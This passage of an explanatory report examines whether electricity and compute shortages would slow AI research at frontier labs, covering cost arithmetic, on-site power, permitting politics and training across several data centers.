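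AI agents bring labs closer to this limit. The formula treats labor and compute as separate inputs, but an AI agent that does research also runs on chips, so progress depends more on compute as AI does more of the research. If AI did all of it, and the amount it did rose and fell with the compute available, a power shortage would reduce both inputs, and 20% less compute would mean 20% slower progress. Labs have not reached that point, and they could probably protect their agents by cutting something else.

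The model did poorly in its only public test. Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. An outside assessment of Anthropic in November, described below, estimated that overall progress was about 2 times as fast, and attributed most of the speedup to AI. But the forecast may have been too low because Greenblatt underestimated how much AI would help the staff, rather than because the exponents were wrong. According to Cotra, Anthropic employees informally report working about 12 times faster with internal models. If that is right, the formula predicts that AI progress would be nearly 3 times as fast with an exponent of 0.45 on compute, and 1.7 times as fast with 0.7. The assessment's estimate lies between these figures, so the test does not show which of the two exponents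 is right.

The example also does not distinguish a one-time loss of compute from slower growth, although the difference is large. Cotra points out that each improvement is harder to find than the last, so labs need ever more labor and compute to keep the same pace. A lab that loses 20% of its experiment compute once, and then grows as before, progresses more slowly at first. But it still has the easier discoveries left to make, so its pace gradually recovers and it ends up with a fixed delay.

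In the standard version of this model, slower growth in experiment compute permanently slows algorithmic progress, because the long-run pace of progress is proportional to 0.55 times the growth rate of labor plus 0.45 times the growth rate of compute. If labor doubled every year and a power shortage caused experiment compute to double each year instead of tripling, algorithmic progress would be about 21% slower, which is the outcome Horton fears.

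### Whether better algorithms make up for missing compute

Defenders of the deployment claim reply that algorithms have been improving so fast that compute matters less than it used to. Kaplan's disclosure that most 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP supports this, and the best evidence comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees.

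According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, although METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is based mainly on scores in Anthropic's own capability index, which have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it.

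Progress can therefore speed up without any faster growth in training compute. But R&D compute is not the same as training compute, and *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that it has probably been growing faster too. If AI makes researchers several times more productive, they generate far more ideas than they can test, and a sensible lab responds by giving them more compute. Suppose AI multiplies labor by K and the lab also multiplies R&D compute by K. In Greenblatt's formula, progress then becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times faster, with 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale coming from labor and 45% from compute. *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, applies this split to METR's 80%, attributing 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute.

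Tadepalli infers the extra compute largely from what a sensible lab would do. The prospectus is consistent with this inference, because Anthropic's R&D compute spending in early 2026 ran at more than twice the 2025 rate. But the company's spending had already been rising quickly, so the figures do not show that R&D compute grew faster than its earlier trend.

The argument also assumes that a lab can buy more compute without paying ever more for each additional unit. Barlark notes that Tadepalli concedes this is probably false. It is certainly false for a lab that has run out of power, which can only get more research compute by outbidding someone else or taking chips away from its customers. The loss from a shortage is then larger than the 10% in the earlier example, because the lab also loses the chance to expand. If AI made researchers four times as fast, algorithmic progress would be four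 times as fast if compute grew to match, but only about 2.1 times as fast if compute could not grow at all. Because progress would speed up even without more compute, an outsider would have trouble seeing that anything was holding the lab back.

Better algorithms probably cushion a power shortage, because they reduce the compute each experiment needs. If the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds in a year, the same power can run three times as many experiments at that level. But researchers want to know whether an idea works in the next model, and some innovations only show their value at large scale, so useful tests tend to grow along with the models. How far researchers can rely on small experiments is one of the main points on which the frontier claim depends, and labs have published very little about it.

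Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. According to Barlark, METR considered experiment compute specifically and saw no significant bottleneck there for the next twelve months. This is probably the best public evidence that a shortage of research compute is not threatening a leading lab's progress.

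The finding's reliability is hard to judge. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, and METR says the deletions included most of the evidence it found most informative. Bot Mutiny and Mowshowitz both point out that the details of bottlenecks were among the deletions. Anthropic also canceled a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion. Outsiders have to trust METR's judgment, although METR had no obvious reason to play down a compute shortage and took no payment for the work.

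At least one employee seems to contradict the finding. Barlark quotes a researcher who told METR that code no longer held up the work and only ideas and compute did. Both can be true, because METR was asking whether a lack of compute would keep progress from accelerating further, while the researcher was describing what slowed the work at the time. Under any formula with a positive exponent on compute, 10% more compute speeds up research somewhat, and a researcher with a queue of untested ideas will notice the lack of it every day. By the 10% test, compute may be the binding constraint on that researcher's work even though Anthropic can expect to have much more of it in a year.

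According to Barlark, Tadepalli explains METR's finding by saying that experiment compute will not hold Anthropic back because the company can acquire more. On this reading, the finding rests partly on a forecast that new data centers will open on time and have electricity. Anthropic has made the same bet on a much larger scale. Downing reports that its prospectus lists about $800 billion in contracts for chips, all of which will need power.

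## Electricity as a share of cost, and the price of waiting for it

A company that has signed $800 billion of contracts for chips can afford expensive electricity. That is the core of Epoch AI's case that American labs will get the power they want. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. In a frontier data center, the chips cost about ten times as much as the electricity.
2. Even if the price of electricity tripled, computing would cost only a little more.
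3. A company that is willing to buy the chips will therefore also pay a high price for electricity.
4. A company that pays a high enough price gets the electricity soon enough to use it.

The numbers largely support steps 1 to 3, which concern what buyers will pay, but step 4, about what sellers can deliver, is much more open to doubt.

### The arithmetic for a 1 GW site

Epoch AI uses a round figure of $30 billion per GW for building a data center. Most of that is spent on servers, which lose their value within a few years as better chips appear. Spread evenly over five years, the capital cost is $6 billion a year. A 1 GW site uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year, which cost $0.53 billion at $60 per megawatt-hour, about an eleventh of the annual capital cost. If the price tripled to $180, the electricity bill would rise to $1.58 billion and the total annual cost would rise 16%, from $6.53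 billion to $7.58 billion. Dylan Patel's figures for an H100 give a similar increase of 14%.

But $60 is low for 2026. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) reports in its *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) that industrial customers paid an average of $96.40 per megawatt-hour in August, 7.3% more than a year earlier. Commercial customers paid $144.70. Large data centers negotiate their own contracts, so neither average is what a particular lab pays, but the industrial price is probably a better starting point than $60.

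Financing, however, raises the annual cost, because the $6 billion leaves out the return that lenders and shareholders expect. At an illustrative rate of 10% a year, equal annual payments on $30 billion over five years would be $7.9 billion each.

| Assumptions for a 1 GW site | Capital cost per year | Electricity per year | Ratio | Rise in total cost if the electricity price triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
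| Base case: $30 billion over five years, $60 per MWh | $6.0 billion | $0.53 billion | 11 | 16% |
| Base case with a 10% return for investors | $7.9 billion | $0.53 billion | 15 | 12% |
| Base case at the average industrial price | $6.0 billion | $0.84 billion | 7 | 25% |
| Base case at the average commercial price | $6.0 billion | $1.27 billion | 5 | 35% |
| Foxconn's estimate for Nvidia's Vera Rubin servers | $7.8 billion | $1.3 billion | 6 | 29% |

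The last row comes from Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Foxconn, which builds servers, expects hardware depreciation (the loss of value as equipment ages) to be six times the power bill. The ratio is below ten because Foxconn's electricity is expensive. The investment firm Bernstein gets the same annual power bill, $1.3 billion, by assuming $150 per megawatt-hour, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. At $60 per megawatt-hour, Foxconn's ratio would be about 15.

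Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* has a more detailed estimate from May 2026, in which a 1 GW site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Even if electricity made up all of the running costs, five years of it would come to $4.5 billion, less than an eighth of the capital cost.

"Ten times" is therefore slightly too high at 2026 prices, and five to eight times is easier to defend unless financing is expensive. The conclusion mostly holds. If the price of electricity tripled from the industrial average, a lab with a fixed budget would have to buy about 20% less compute. That is more than "little", but a tripling is an extreme case. Even $180 per megawatt-hour is well below the $290 that the average Californian customer paid in August.

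### What a small cost share leaves open

Because electricity is a small share of the cost, buyers will tolerate a high price for it. Suppose a lab already owns the chips, and the computing is worth exactly the $6.53 billion a year that the lab expected to pay for it. The lab would then rather run the site than leave it idle at any electricity price up to about $745 per megawatt-hour, which is more than twelve times the base price and which few other customers could pay.

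But a site can't compute anything without power, however little the power would have cost. A high bid adds to the electricity supply only if someone can build a plant, a line or a substation in time. Otherwise, it only decides who gets the existing supply. One lab can outbid a factory for power, but labs that bid against each other for the same turbine don't increase the total supply.

In the United States, electricity prices often don't reflect a shortage of grid connections. According to the EIA, most retail electricity charges follow rates that state regulators approve. A utility therefore generally can't sell its next large connection to the highest bidder, and applicants wait in a queue. A company may have a reasonable electricity bill and still have an empty data hall because it is waiting for a connection.

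### What a month of waiting costs

In the base case, the site loses $30 billion of value over 60 months, or $0.5 billion a month. If the chips sit idle for a month because the power has not arrived, the company wastes about as much as a year of the site's electricity would cost.

This explains why buyers pay so much to get power sooner. Tripling the electricity price costs an extra $1.05 billion a year, the same as two months of delay. Over the full five years, it costs $5.3 billion. A company should therefore pay triple for immediate power if waiting for ordinary power would leave finished halls and chips idle for more than ten and a half months.

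The $0.5 billion loss applies when the chips have already arrived. A lab that sees the delay coming will order them later or install them elsewhere. Chips bought a year later also do about 40% more computation per watt, so a lab that has not yet bought its chips recovers part of its loss. But the figure could also be too low, because depreciation reflects only what the lab paid for its chips. Anthropic took in about $1.80 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the first half of 2026, so a month without 1 GW of capacity could cost a lab with waiting customers more than $0.5 billion. The research it could not do would be a further, unpriced loss.

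### What a premium buys

Companies that cannot wait for grid power mostly generate electricity on site, usually from natural gas. The times and costs below come from Epoch AI, except for the xAI case, from Ostrovsky.

| Route | Time | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines at xAI's first Memphis site | 122 days for a 140 MW data center | Needs turbines that are already available |
| New small gas turbines | 18 to 24 months from order to operation | Over 50% dearer than large plants in some cases |
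| New large gas plant | 36 to 48 months from order to operation | Cheapest gas option |
| Off-grid solar with batteries and some gas | About 2 years, by its proponents' estimate | Land, and long periods without sun |

xAI rented gas generation before it had a grid connection, and reportedly ran turbines before it had permits for them. It also imported a gas plant from overseas, taking it apart for the journey. People had told the company that the Memphis cluster would take two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Finishing in 122 days saved about 20 months. At the base case's $30 billion per GW, 140 MW of capacity loses about $70 million of value a month, so the time saved was worth around $1.4 billion.

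Not every company can repeat this, because the stock of turbines for rent is limited. A company that has to order new ones can choose between two types. A large combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust heat of its gas turbines to drive a steam turbine as well, which saves fuel but takes longer to build. A simple-cycle plant has no steam turbine, and the smaller simple-cycle turbines are adapted jet engines. These smaller turbines arrive at least a year sooner but burn more fuel for each megawatt-hour. If a combined-cycle plant costs $2 billion per GW (an assumption for illustration), paying 50% more for the smaller turbines adds $1 billion per GW, as much as two months of idle chips would cost. On these numbers, the smaller turbines would be a good buy even at double the price of a combined-cycle plant.

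On-site generation can also power a data center before it connects to the grid. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Epoch AI expects to cost $32 billion, was to start on its own gas plant and then add a grid connection as it grew.

For the industry as a whole, the limit is how many turbines the factories can make. In December 2025 Epoch AI added up the plans of two of the three biggest manufacturers, GE Vernova and Siemens, and got more than 200 GW of turbines by 2030. But it noted that American customers provide only 20% to 40% of these companies' revenue, and that grid planners count on only about 80% of a gas plant's capacity at peak demand. If the US share stayed the same, 200 GW of turbines would give American buyers of every kind about 32 to 64 GW of dependable power. Epoch AI's aggressive forecast for American AI data centers in 2030 is 100 GW.

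AI companies could take turbines from other buyers, as Epoch AI suggests, and at $745 per megawatt-hour they would outbid most of them. Manufacturers could also expand further, but a new factory or power plant has to recover its cost over much more than five years, and its owner can't be sure AI demand will last. Labs could reduce that risk by paying in advance, and an extra $2 billion is small compared with $30 billion of servers and buildings. Even so, Epoch AI notes that spending on power had been fairly conservative up to the end of 2025.

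Solar panels, by contrast, are plentiful, and the US installed 40 GW in 2024, but most of the capacity is unused at any given hour. Epoch AI divides solar capacity by five to estimate how much data center demand it can support. By that rule, a 1 GW site needs 5 GW of panels, which would cover about 150 square kilometers, or two and a half times the area of Manhattan. The site also needs storage to run through the night. If batteries cost $200 per kilowatt-hour, also an illustrative figure, storing 16 hours of supply for 1 GW costs $3.2 billion. That is roughly a tenth of the cost of the site and little more than the cost of leaving its chips idle for six months.

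So cost would not rule out solar either. According to a report that Epoch AI cites, the American Southwest has room for more than 1,000 GW of off-grid solar power for data centers, in separate systems of 100 MW to 1 GW each. The report's estimate of around two years to complete a system looks optimistic, because it allows one to two years for land and permits and another one to two for construction. Ostrovsky points out that today's batteries run down after a few hours, so a cloudy week still requires gas power. As of December 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plan for a gigawatt-scale data center that would run mainly on solar.

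### Cutting use at the peak

Demand response, an agreement to use less electricity when the grid is near its peak, needs hardly any new equipment. Utilities build enough plants and lines for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings of the year, so they have spare capacity most of the time. A data center that promises to cut its use when demand is highest could connect without adding to the peak.

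Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, estimated how much new demand the American grid could accept on these terms. According to Utility Dive, they studied 22 grid areas that account for 95% of US demand. They found room for 76 GW if the new users cut 0.25% of their maximum annual consumption, and 126 GW if those users cut 1%.

A 0.25% cut is equivalent to 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. Epoch AI explains that the cuts would actually be partial and spread over about 85 hours, with the site losing roughly a quarter of its power in each. For the 1 GW site in the base case, 0.25% of the annual capital cost is $15 million, while a month of delay costs over thirty times as much. Promising to accept these cuts therefore pays for itself if it gets the site connected even a few weeks earlier, yet demand response still isn't normal practice.

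The US has built 100 GW of power plants before, but nobody has tried having data centers cut their use on request at anything like this scale, so Epoch AI worries that the estimate may be too optimistic. A grid operator also has to be certain that the data centers will cut their use when it asks, because failing to do so could cause a blackout for everyone else. S&P Global reports that at a cut of 0.5%, the region with the most room for new demand is PJM, the grid that covers much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, with 18 GW, while Texas has 10 GW. Even a region with spare power plants can lack a power line to a particular site. The 76 GW would also have to serve every kind of new user.

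The terms are another obstacle. PJM proposed letting data centers avoid certain charges if they agreed to lose power first in an emergency, and said it would require this if too few volunteered. Data center companies objected to getting worse service than existing customers, and utilities said PJM had no authority to make the arrangement compulsory. Individual companies have made faster progress. Google has agreed to demand response in Indiana and Tennessee, and the startup Emerald AI has been working on it with Oracle and Nvidia.

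A lab can pause much of its own work. Chips fail often enough to sometimes stop a large training run, so operators already save their progress regularly and restart from the last saved point. Losing 0.25% of the time to power cuts would delay a 100-day run by six hours, or by 22 hours if all of the year's cuts fell within it. Running experiments and generating synthetic data or practice answers for reinforcement learning are even easier to interrupt, because a lab can switch off a quarter of the machines and leave the others running.

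Customers won't wait until the evening for an answer, but a company can send their requests to another region. The distance adds little delay. A signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, according to Epoch AI, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a long answer. But the other region must have free chips, and a heat wave can cover several states. Interruptible power therefore seems to suit research at least as well as it suits serving users, which supports the view that labs can keep training through a shortage.

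Diesel generators, which most data centers keep for blackouts, could in theory power the whole facility during peak demand, but the US Clean Air Act makes that hard. It imposes major permitting requirements on facilities that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year, and Epoch AI calculates that gigawatt-scale generators could reach that threshold within a few hours.

### Permits and votes

All of these routes require permission, and a high electricity budget does little to obtain it. Texas shows how quickly a state can stop granting it. Epoch AI's guide to AI data centers described Texas as having abundant gas and less red tape, and in November 2025 its governor, Greg Abbott, wanted it to be an epicenter of AI development. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes how Abbott changed course as rural anger grew before the election. On August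 3, 2026, he stopped new data centers from connecting to the state's grid until they had provided information for an audit. On September 21, he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to them. On-site gas turbines need air permits, so the second order also threatened the usual way to power a data center without a grid connection.

The pause was less complete than it sounded. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two watchdog groups counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order, although the regulator said it was complying. Abbott lost the election, and permitting resumed on November 17 (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). Eight weeks of depreciation on 1 GW of idle chips comes to almost $1 billion, but a site still waiting for its permit is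 unlikely to have had its chips installed.

The bigger risk is a data center moratorium. Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned on one that would last until the state passes laws on matters such as water and electricity (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The legislative session that could pass them ends in mid-2027. Data centers under construction in Texas include Nexus Hubbard, a 6.4 GW site meant mostly for Anthropic. It is unclear whether a moratorium would affect work already under way, but a lab that puts so much of its future capacity in one state depends on that state's politics.

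On November 3, the day Hinojosa won, voters elsewhere decided 41 local measures on data centers in ten states and sided against the industry in 40. Ohio held 21 of the votes. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a data center of up to 1.4 GW, voters removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that 77% of the overall vote went against data centers and that citizens, rather than officials, had started more than half of the measures.

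Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, an opinion piece sympathetic to data center opponents, says that a network of groups with AI industry backing spent millions on races across the country and got little for it. Several Ohio bans passed with more than 70% of the vote.

Money might do more if it went to the people affected. At $30 billion per GW, each month of delay to Meta's full site in Piqua would lose the company about $0.7 billion of value. It could give every resident $10,000 for $200 million, the value lost in about nine days. Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters' main complaints include higher bills, land use and local control. A developer can address the bills by paying the full cost of the grid equipment it needs, which Abbott had already demanded in June. But it can't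 easily compensate people who object to the noise or pollution, or who don't want a company to decide what happens to their town.

Building quickly can also make public consent harder to get. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory diseases, spiked in neighborhoods near xAI's turbines in Memphis. Mahoney traces much of the national opposition back to the groups that fought that site. xAI's speed saved it 20 months but may have delayed later builders somewhat.

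It is hard to say how much capacity the votes will stop. A town that bans data centers can push a project into the next county, and some of the Ohio bans were precautions taken before anyone had proposed a project. State governments matter more. New York imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centers in July (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*), and the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have also called for a pause. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned American capacity. Much of that capacity may still be built, either under stricter conditions or elsewhere.

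Step 4 of the cost-share argument therefore holds in some places and fails in others. A company with money can usually get a few hundred megawatts quickly if it finds a willing community and available turbines. Getting several gigawatts at one site requires many more turbines and the lasting support of one state, so Epoch AI's prediction of "months but not years" is less safe for a site that size than it was in December 2025, when Epoch made it.

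### The same argument applies to inference

The four steps apply to inference as well as training. A chip costs the same whether it trains a model or serves users, and it is equally useless without electricity. If labs will pay for power to train because electricity is a small share of the cost, they will also pay for power to serve users, who cover part of the bill. Power is also easier to find for inference, which can use spare capacity at many small sites.

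A higher electricity price would most affect computing that is worth only slightly more than it costs, which could be a free chatbot that earns little or a speculative experiment that a researcher could do without. The cost-share argument therefore cannot show that users would bear a shortage. If step 4 holds, users should not go short either. If it fails, the lab has too little power for everything it wants to do, and the price of electricity does not determine whether its researchers or its customers get less computing.

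## Power at one site and power in total: splitting a run across data centers

A frontier lab has chips in many data centers. One site may have too little power for a particular job, or all the sites together may have too little for everything the lab wants to do. Suppose a lab has ten sites of 100 MW each. If a training run has to stay at one site, it can use only 100 MW. The lab can use the other 900 MW to serve customers or run experiments, but not to make the run larger. Adding another 100 MW site would raise the lab's total power by 10% without allowing a larger run.

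Large amounts of power are hard to get at one site. In 2024 John Ketchum, the head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said that some sites could readily take 1 GW but 5 GW would need some work. Epoch AI, which reports his remark, adds that requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process. Even the highest-capacity American transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances.

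### Why training seemed to need one place

Patel and colleagues argued in March 2024 that the shortage of data centers hurt training most, because of limits on capacity at a single site. Training has no users waiting for an answer, so a lab can put a training cluster almost anywhere with cheap power. But a common rule of thumb was to place every rack in the cluster within 30 meters of the center of the network, because the cheaper optical links reached only about 50 meters. They expected inference to become the larger use eventually, but a lab can spread inference over many buildings, so it needs only enough capacity in total.

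The 30-meter rule was about cost and speed, and longer links did exist. By September 2024, the same three analysts were describing a way around it in *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024). They wrote that construction times, permits and power had brought single-site training close to a breaking point, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already carrying out plans to train large models across several campuses.

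### How several sites train one model

Training proceeds in small steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, and the chips compute a gradient, a list of numbers that the training program uses to adjust each of the model's parameters. The next step begins after the program has made these adjustments.

The simplest way to divide this work among distant sites is data parallelism. Every site keeps a complete copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The sites then synchronize by averaging their gradients and making the same adjustment to every copy. Sites can differ in size, since one with three-quarters as many chips can take three-quarters as much text. Apart from rounding, the average is the gradient that a single large site would have computed, so the finished model should be just as good. The drawback is that chips spend time waiting for the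 sites to synchronize.

Labs also divide the model among chips, for example by splitting individual matrix multiplications. Those chips have to exchange data far more often than with data parallelism, so Nvidia divides the model only within each data center and uses data parallelism between data centers.

How long the sites wait depends on latency and bandwidth. Latency is the delay before a signal arrives, about 5 microseconds per kilometer of optical fiber. Bandwidth is how many bits a link carries per second.

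synchronization time = latency + (parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ bandwidth

The gradient contains one number for each parameter, however much text is in the batch. Doubling the batch therefore halves the number of synchronizations without adding any data to each one. With a large enough batch, the waiting would hardly matter. But the purpose of a bigger batch is to estimate the right adjustment more precisely, and beyond a certain point, called the critical batch size, extra precision is worth very little. The critical batch size thus limits how much time the sites have between synchronizations:

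time per batch = run duration × batch size ÷ training tokens

If no communication happens while the chips are computing, the slowdown is the synchronization time divided by the time per batch.

### A 10 GW run at 23 sites

In October 2025 Epoch AI used this method to design a training run that would draw 10 GW. It chose 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern half of the United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and imagined a data center beside each one. A 4,800 km ring of fiber would connect the data centers. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for any given token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.

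| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6 FLOP × 4 trillion parameters × 2,000 trillion tokens | about 5 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Number of batches | 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion per batch | 1.8 million |
| Time per batch | 100 days ÷ 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds |
| Data per synchronization | 72 trillion parameters × 16 bits | 1.15 petabits |
| Sending time | 1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second | 190 milliseconds |
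| Latency | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds | 24 milliseconds |
| Synchronization time | sending time + latency | about 220 milliseconds |

The 220 milliseconds add just under 5% to each batch, so a run that would take 100 days at one site takes at most 105. The real delay would probably be shorter, because the chips compute the gradient one layer at a time and the sites can send each layer's gradient as soon as it is ready, while the chips work on the rest.

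Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but it is cheap to provide on land. Most of the expense is burying the cable, at about $53,000 per kilometer, and adding more fibers to the same trench costs little. Epoch AI estimates a total of $410 million, with $290 million for the fiber and its installation and $120 million for switches. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the server racks $150 billion, so the network adds less than 0.2% to their cost.

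### The assumptions that carry the result

The batch size matters most. Epoch AI gets its figure of 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating from Bergsma and colleagues, who found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. Nobody has trained a model on close to 2,000 trillion tokens. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports using batches of at most 63 million tokens to train DeepSeek-V3. The table shows what the formulas above give for a few less favorable cases.

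| Change to the design | Time per batch | Synchronization time | Slowdown without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 s | 0.22 s | 5% |
| 1 petabit per second instead of 6 | 4.8 s | 1.18 s | 25% |
| Larger model, fewer tokens (20 per active parameter instead of 500) | 10.6 s | 0.98 s | 9% |
| Batches of 63 million tokens | 0.27 s | 0.22 s | 79% |
| Batches of 63 million tokens and 60 petabits per second | 0.27 s | 0.04 s | 16% |

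A lab can fix a bandwidth shortage by spending more. At Epoch AI's prices, doubling the bandwidth would add about $150 million, since the trench is already there. Patel and colleagues thought 1 petabit per second, the figure in the second row, was realistic between distant regions in the near future, so supplying 6 petabits per second might take some years of construction.

Spending more helps less with latency. Patel and colleagues calculated that a signal needs 43 milliseconds to cross the United States and return, and considered that hard to overcome in ordinary synchronized training. Epoch AI considers a similar delay almost negligible. The disagreement is about the time per batch, because 43 milliseconds is less than 1% of a 4.8-second batch but 16% of a 0.27-second batch. If very large runs can't use very large batches, splitting them over thousands of kilometers becomes much less attractive.

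The exact length of the fiber matters less. In a test described below, Nvidia measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between sites about 1,000 km apart. That is roughly twice what Epoch AI's figure for fiber implies, presumably because cables take detours and equipment adds delays. Doubling the latency in the 10 GW design would still leave the slowdown at about 5%.

Smaller runs are also easier to split. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, a run with a fifth of the compute has a model less than half the size and about 50% more time per batch, so it would need only about 1.8 petabits per second of bandwidth for the same slowdown. That run would use 10^28 FLOP and draw 2 GW, the power Anthropic expected in 2025 to need for a single run in 2027. Epoch AI's example is also harder to split than a real run, because Epoch AI assumes that all of the compute goes to pretraining. In practice, much of it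 would go to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which distant sites can share more easily.

The remaining assumption is that the power is available. Epoch AI's 23 plants have a combined 10.03 GW of spare capacity, so the design would need a replacement if one owner refused. Epoch AI thinks these particular plants are unlikely to be available and offers them as an indication of what a company could find nearby. Rock Springs in Maryland, the plant with the most spare capacity, generates 2% of what it could in a year because it runs only when local demand peaks. Data centers beside plants like this would have to use less power at those times or bring another source.

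### What companies have done

Google was the first to train a frontier model this way. It trained Gemini 1 Ultra across multiple data centers, according to Patel and colleagues, although *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, published by Transformer, notes that the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. For Gemini 2.5, Epoch AI suspects that Google used two to four buildings close together, possibly on one campus in Ohio. Google has put its data centers in clusters that suit this approach. Three of its sites around Omaha are about 15 miles apart, and a fourth is about 50 miles away. Patel and colleagues expected the four to form a 1 GW training cluster by 2026. Latency over such distances is well under a millisecond each way, so Google's experience is weak evidence that training would work across a 4,800 km ring.

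Nvidia tested a longer distance by training a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 GPUs, first with all of them in one data center in Chicago and then with half in Ashburn, Virginia. The divided run kept more than 96% of the original speed, and utilization fell from 51% to 49%. To limit traffic on the long link, the GPUs in each data center combined their gradients before exchanging data with the other site. They also sent the data in small pieces while other work continued.

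Because the two sites synchronized at every step, there is little reason to worry about the model's quality. The test's small scale is a bigger limitation. If the GPUs were H100s, the whole test drew about 4.5 MW, less than a typical 10^26 FLOP run and about one two-thousandth of the power in Epoch AI's design. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the chips and networking equipment that such runs need. Still, the test measured how a real 1,000 km link affects the training speed of a large model, the part of the argument that people most often doubted.

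Microsoft has built the infrastructure at close to full scale. In October 2025 it opened a data center near Atlanta with a dedicated fiber link to its site in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire. Both sites are part of Microsoft's Fairwater series. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), large training jobs are quickly outgrowing the power and space at one facility, and the company laid 120,000 miles of new fiber in a year. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives land and power as the reasons for building so far apart. In the same piece, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said that training across regions was becoming necessary, and that others had not met the problem because they had not reached Microsoft's scale.

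Neither announcement names a model that Microsoft or its customers trained across the two sites, and it isn't clear that a training run would need more than the Atlanta site. Epoch AI estimates that site's IT power at 636 MW. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates its useful training speed at about 3 × 10^20 FLOP per second, enough for a run of 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Most of the 2026 Claude models took less than a twenty-fifth of that. So far, the link may be more useful for sending separate jobs to whichever site has idle chips, which Microsoft also lists as one of its purposes.

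Other companies have followed. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Meta was planning to train across several campuses to assemble Prometheus, its 1 GW cluster in Ohio. *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the network for Prometheus spanned more than 100 km by late 2026. Smaller customers can now rent GPUs in two data centers 83 km apart through a commercial service that presents them as one cluster (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that join data centers in different regions.

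### Synchronizing less often

All of these projects rely on fast dedicated fiber. A different approach works over ordinary links because the sites synchronize less often. Its best-known version is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps in the original work. The sites then average the changes in their parameters since the last synchronization and use the result to update a shared copy. With 500 steps between synchronizations, they send 500 times less data than if they synchronized after every step.

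Unlike ordinary data parallelism, this changes the training itself. The copies drift apart between synchronizations, and averaging them doesn't give the same model as training one copy on all the text. In the original experiments the loss of quality was small, but it grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI cites results by Charles and colleagues in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5.

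If the loss keeps growing at that rate, splitting a run across 23 sites would be like training with about 1.8 times less compute. A 10 GW run would then produce a model that a single site could have trained with about 5.4 GW. A lab that used DiLoCo to avoid building a $410 million network would waste almost half of its electricity, which makes no sense when power is the scarce input. DiLoCo is more useful where dedicated fiber is impossible or would take too long to build.

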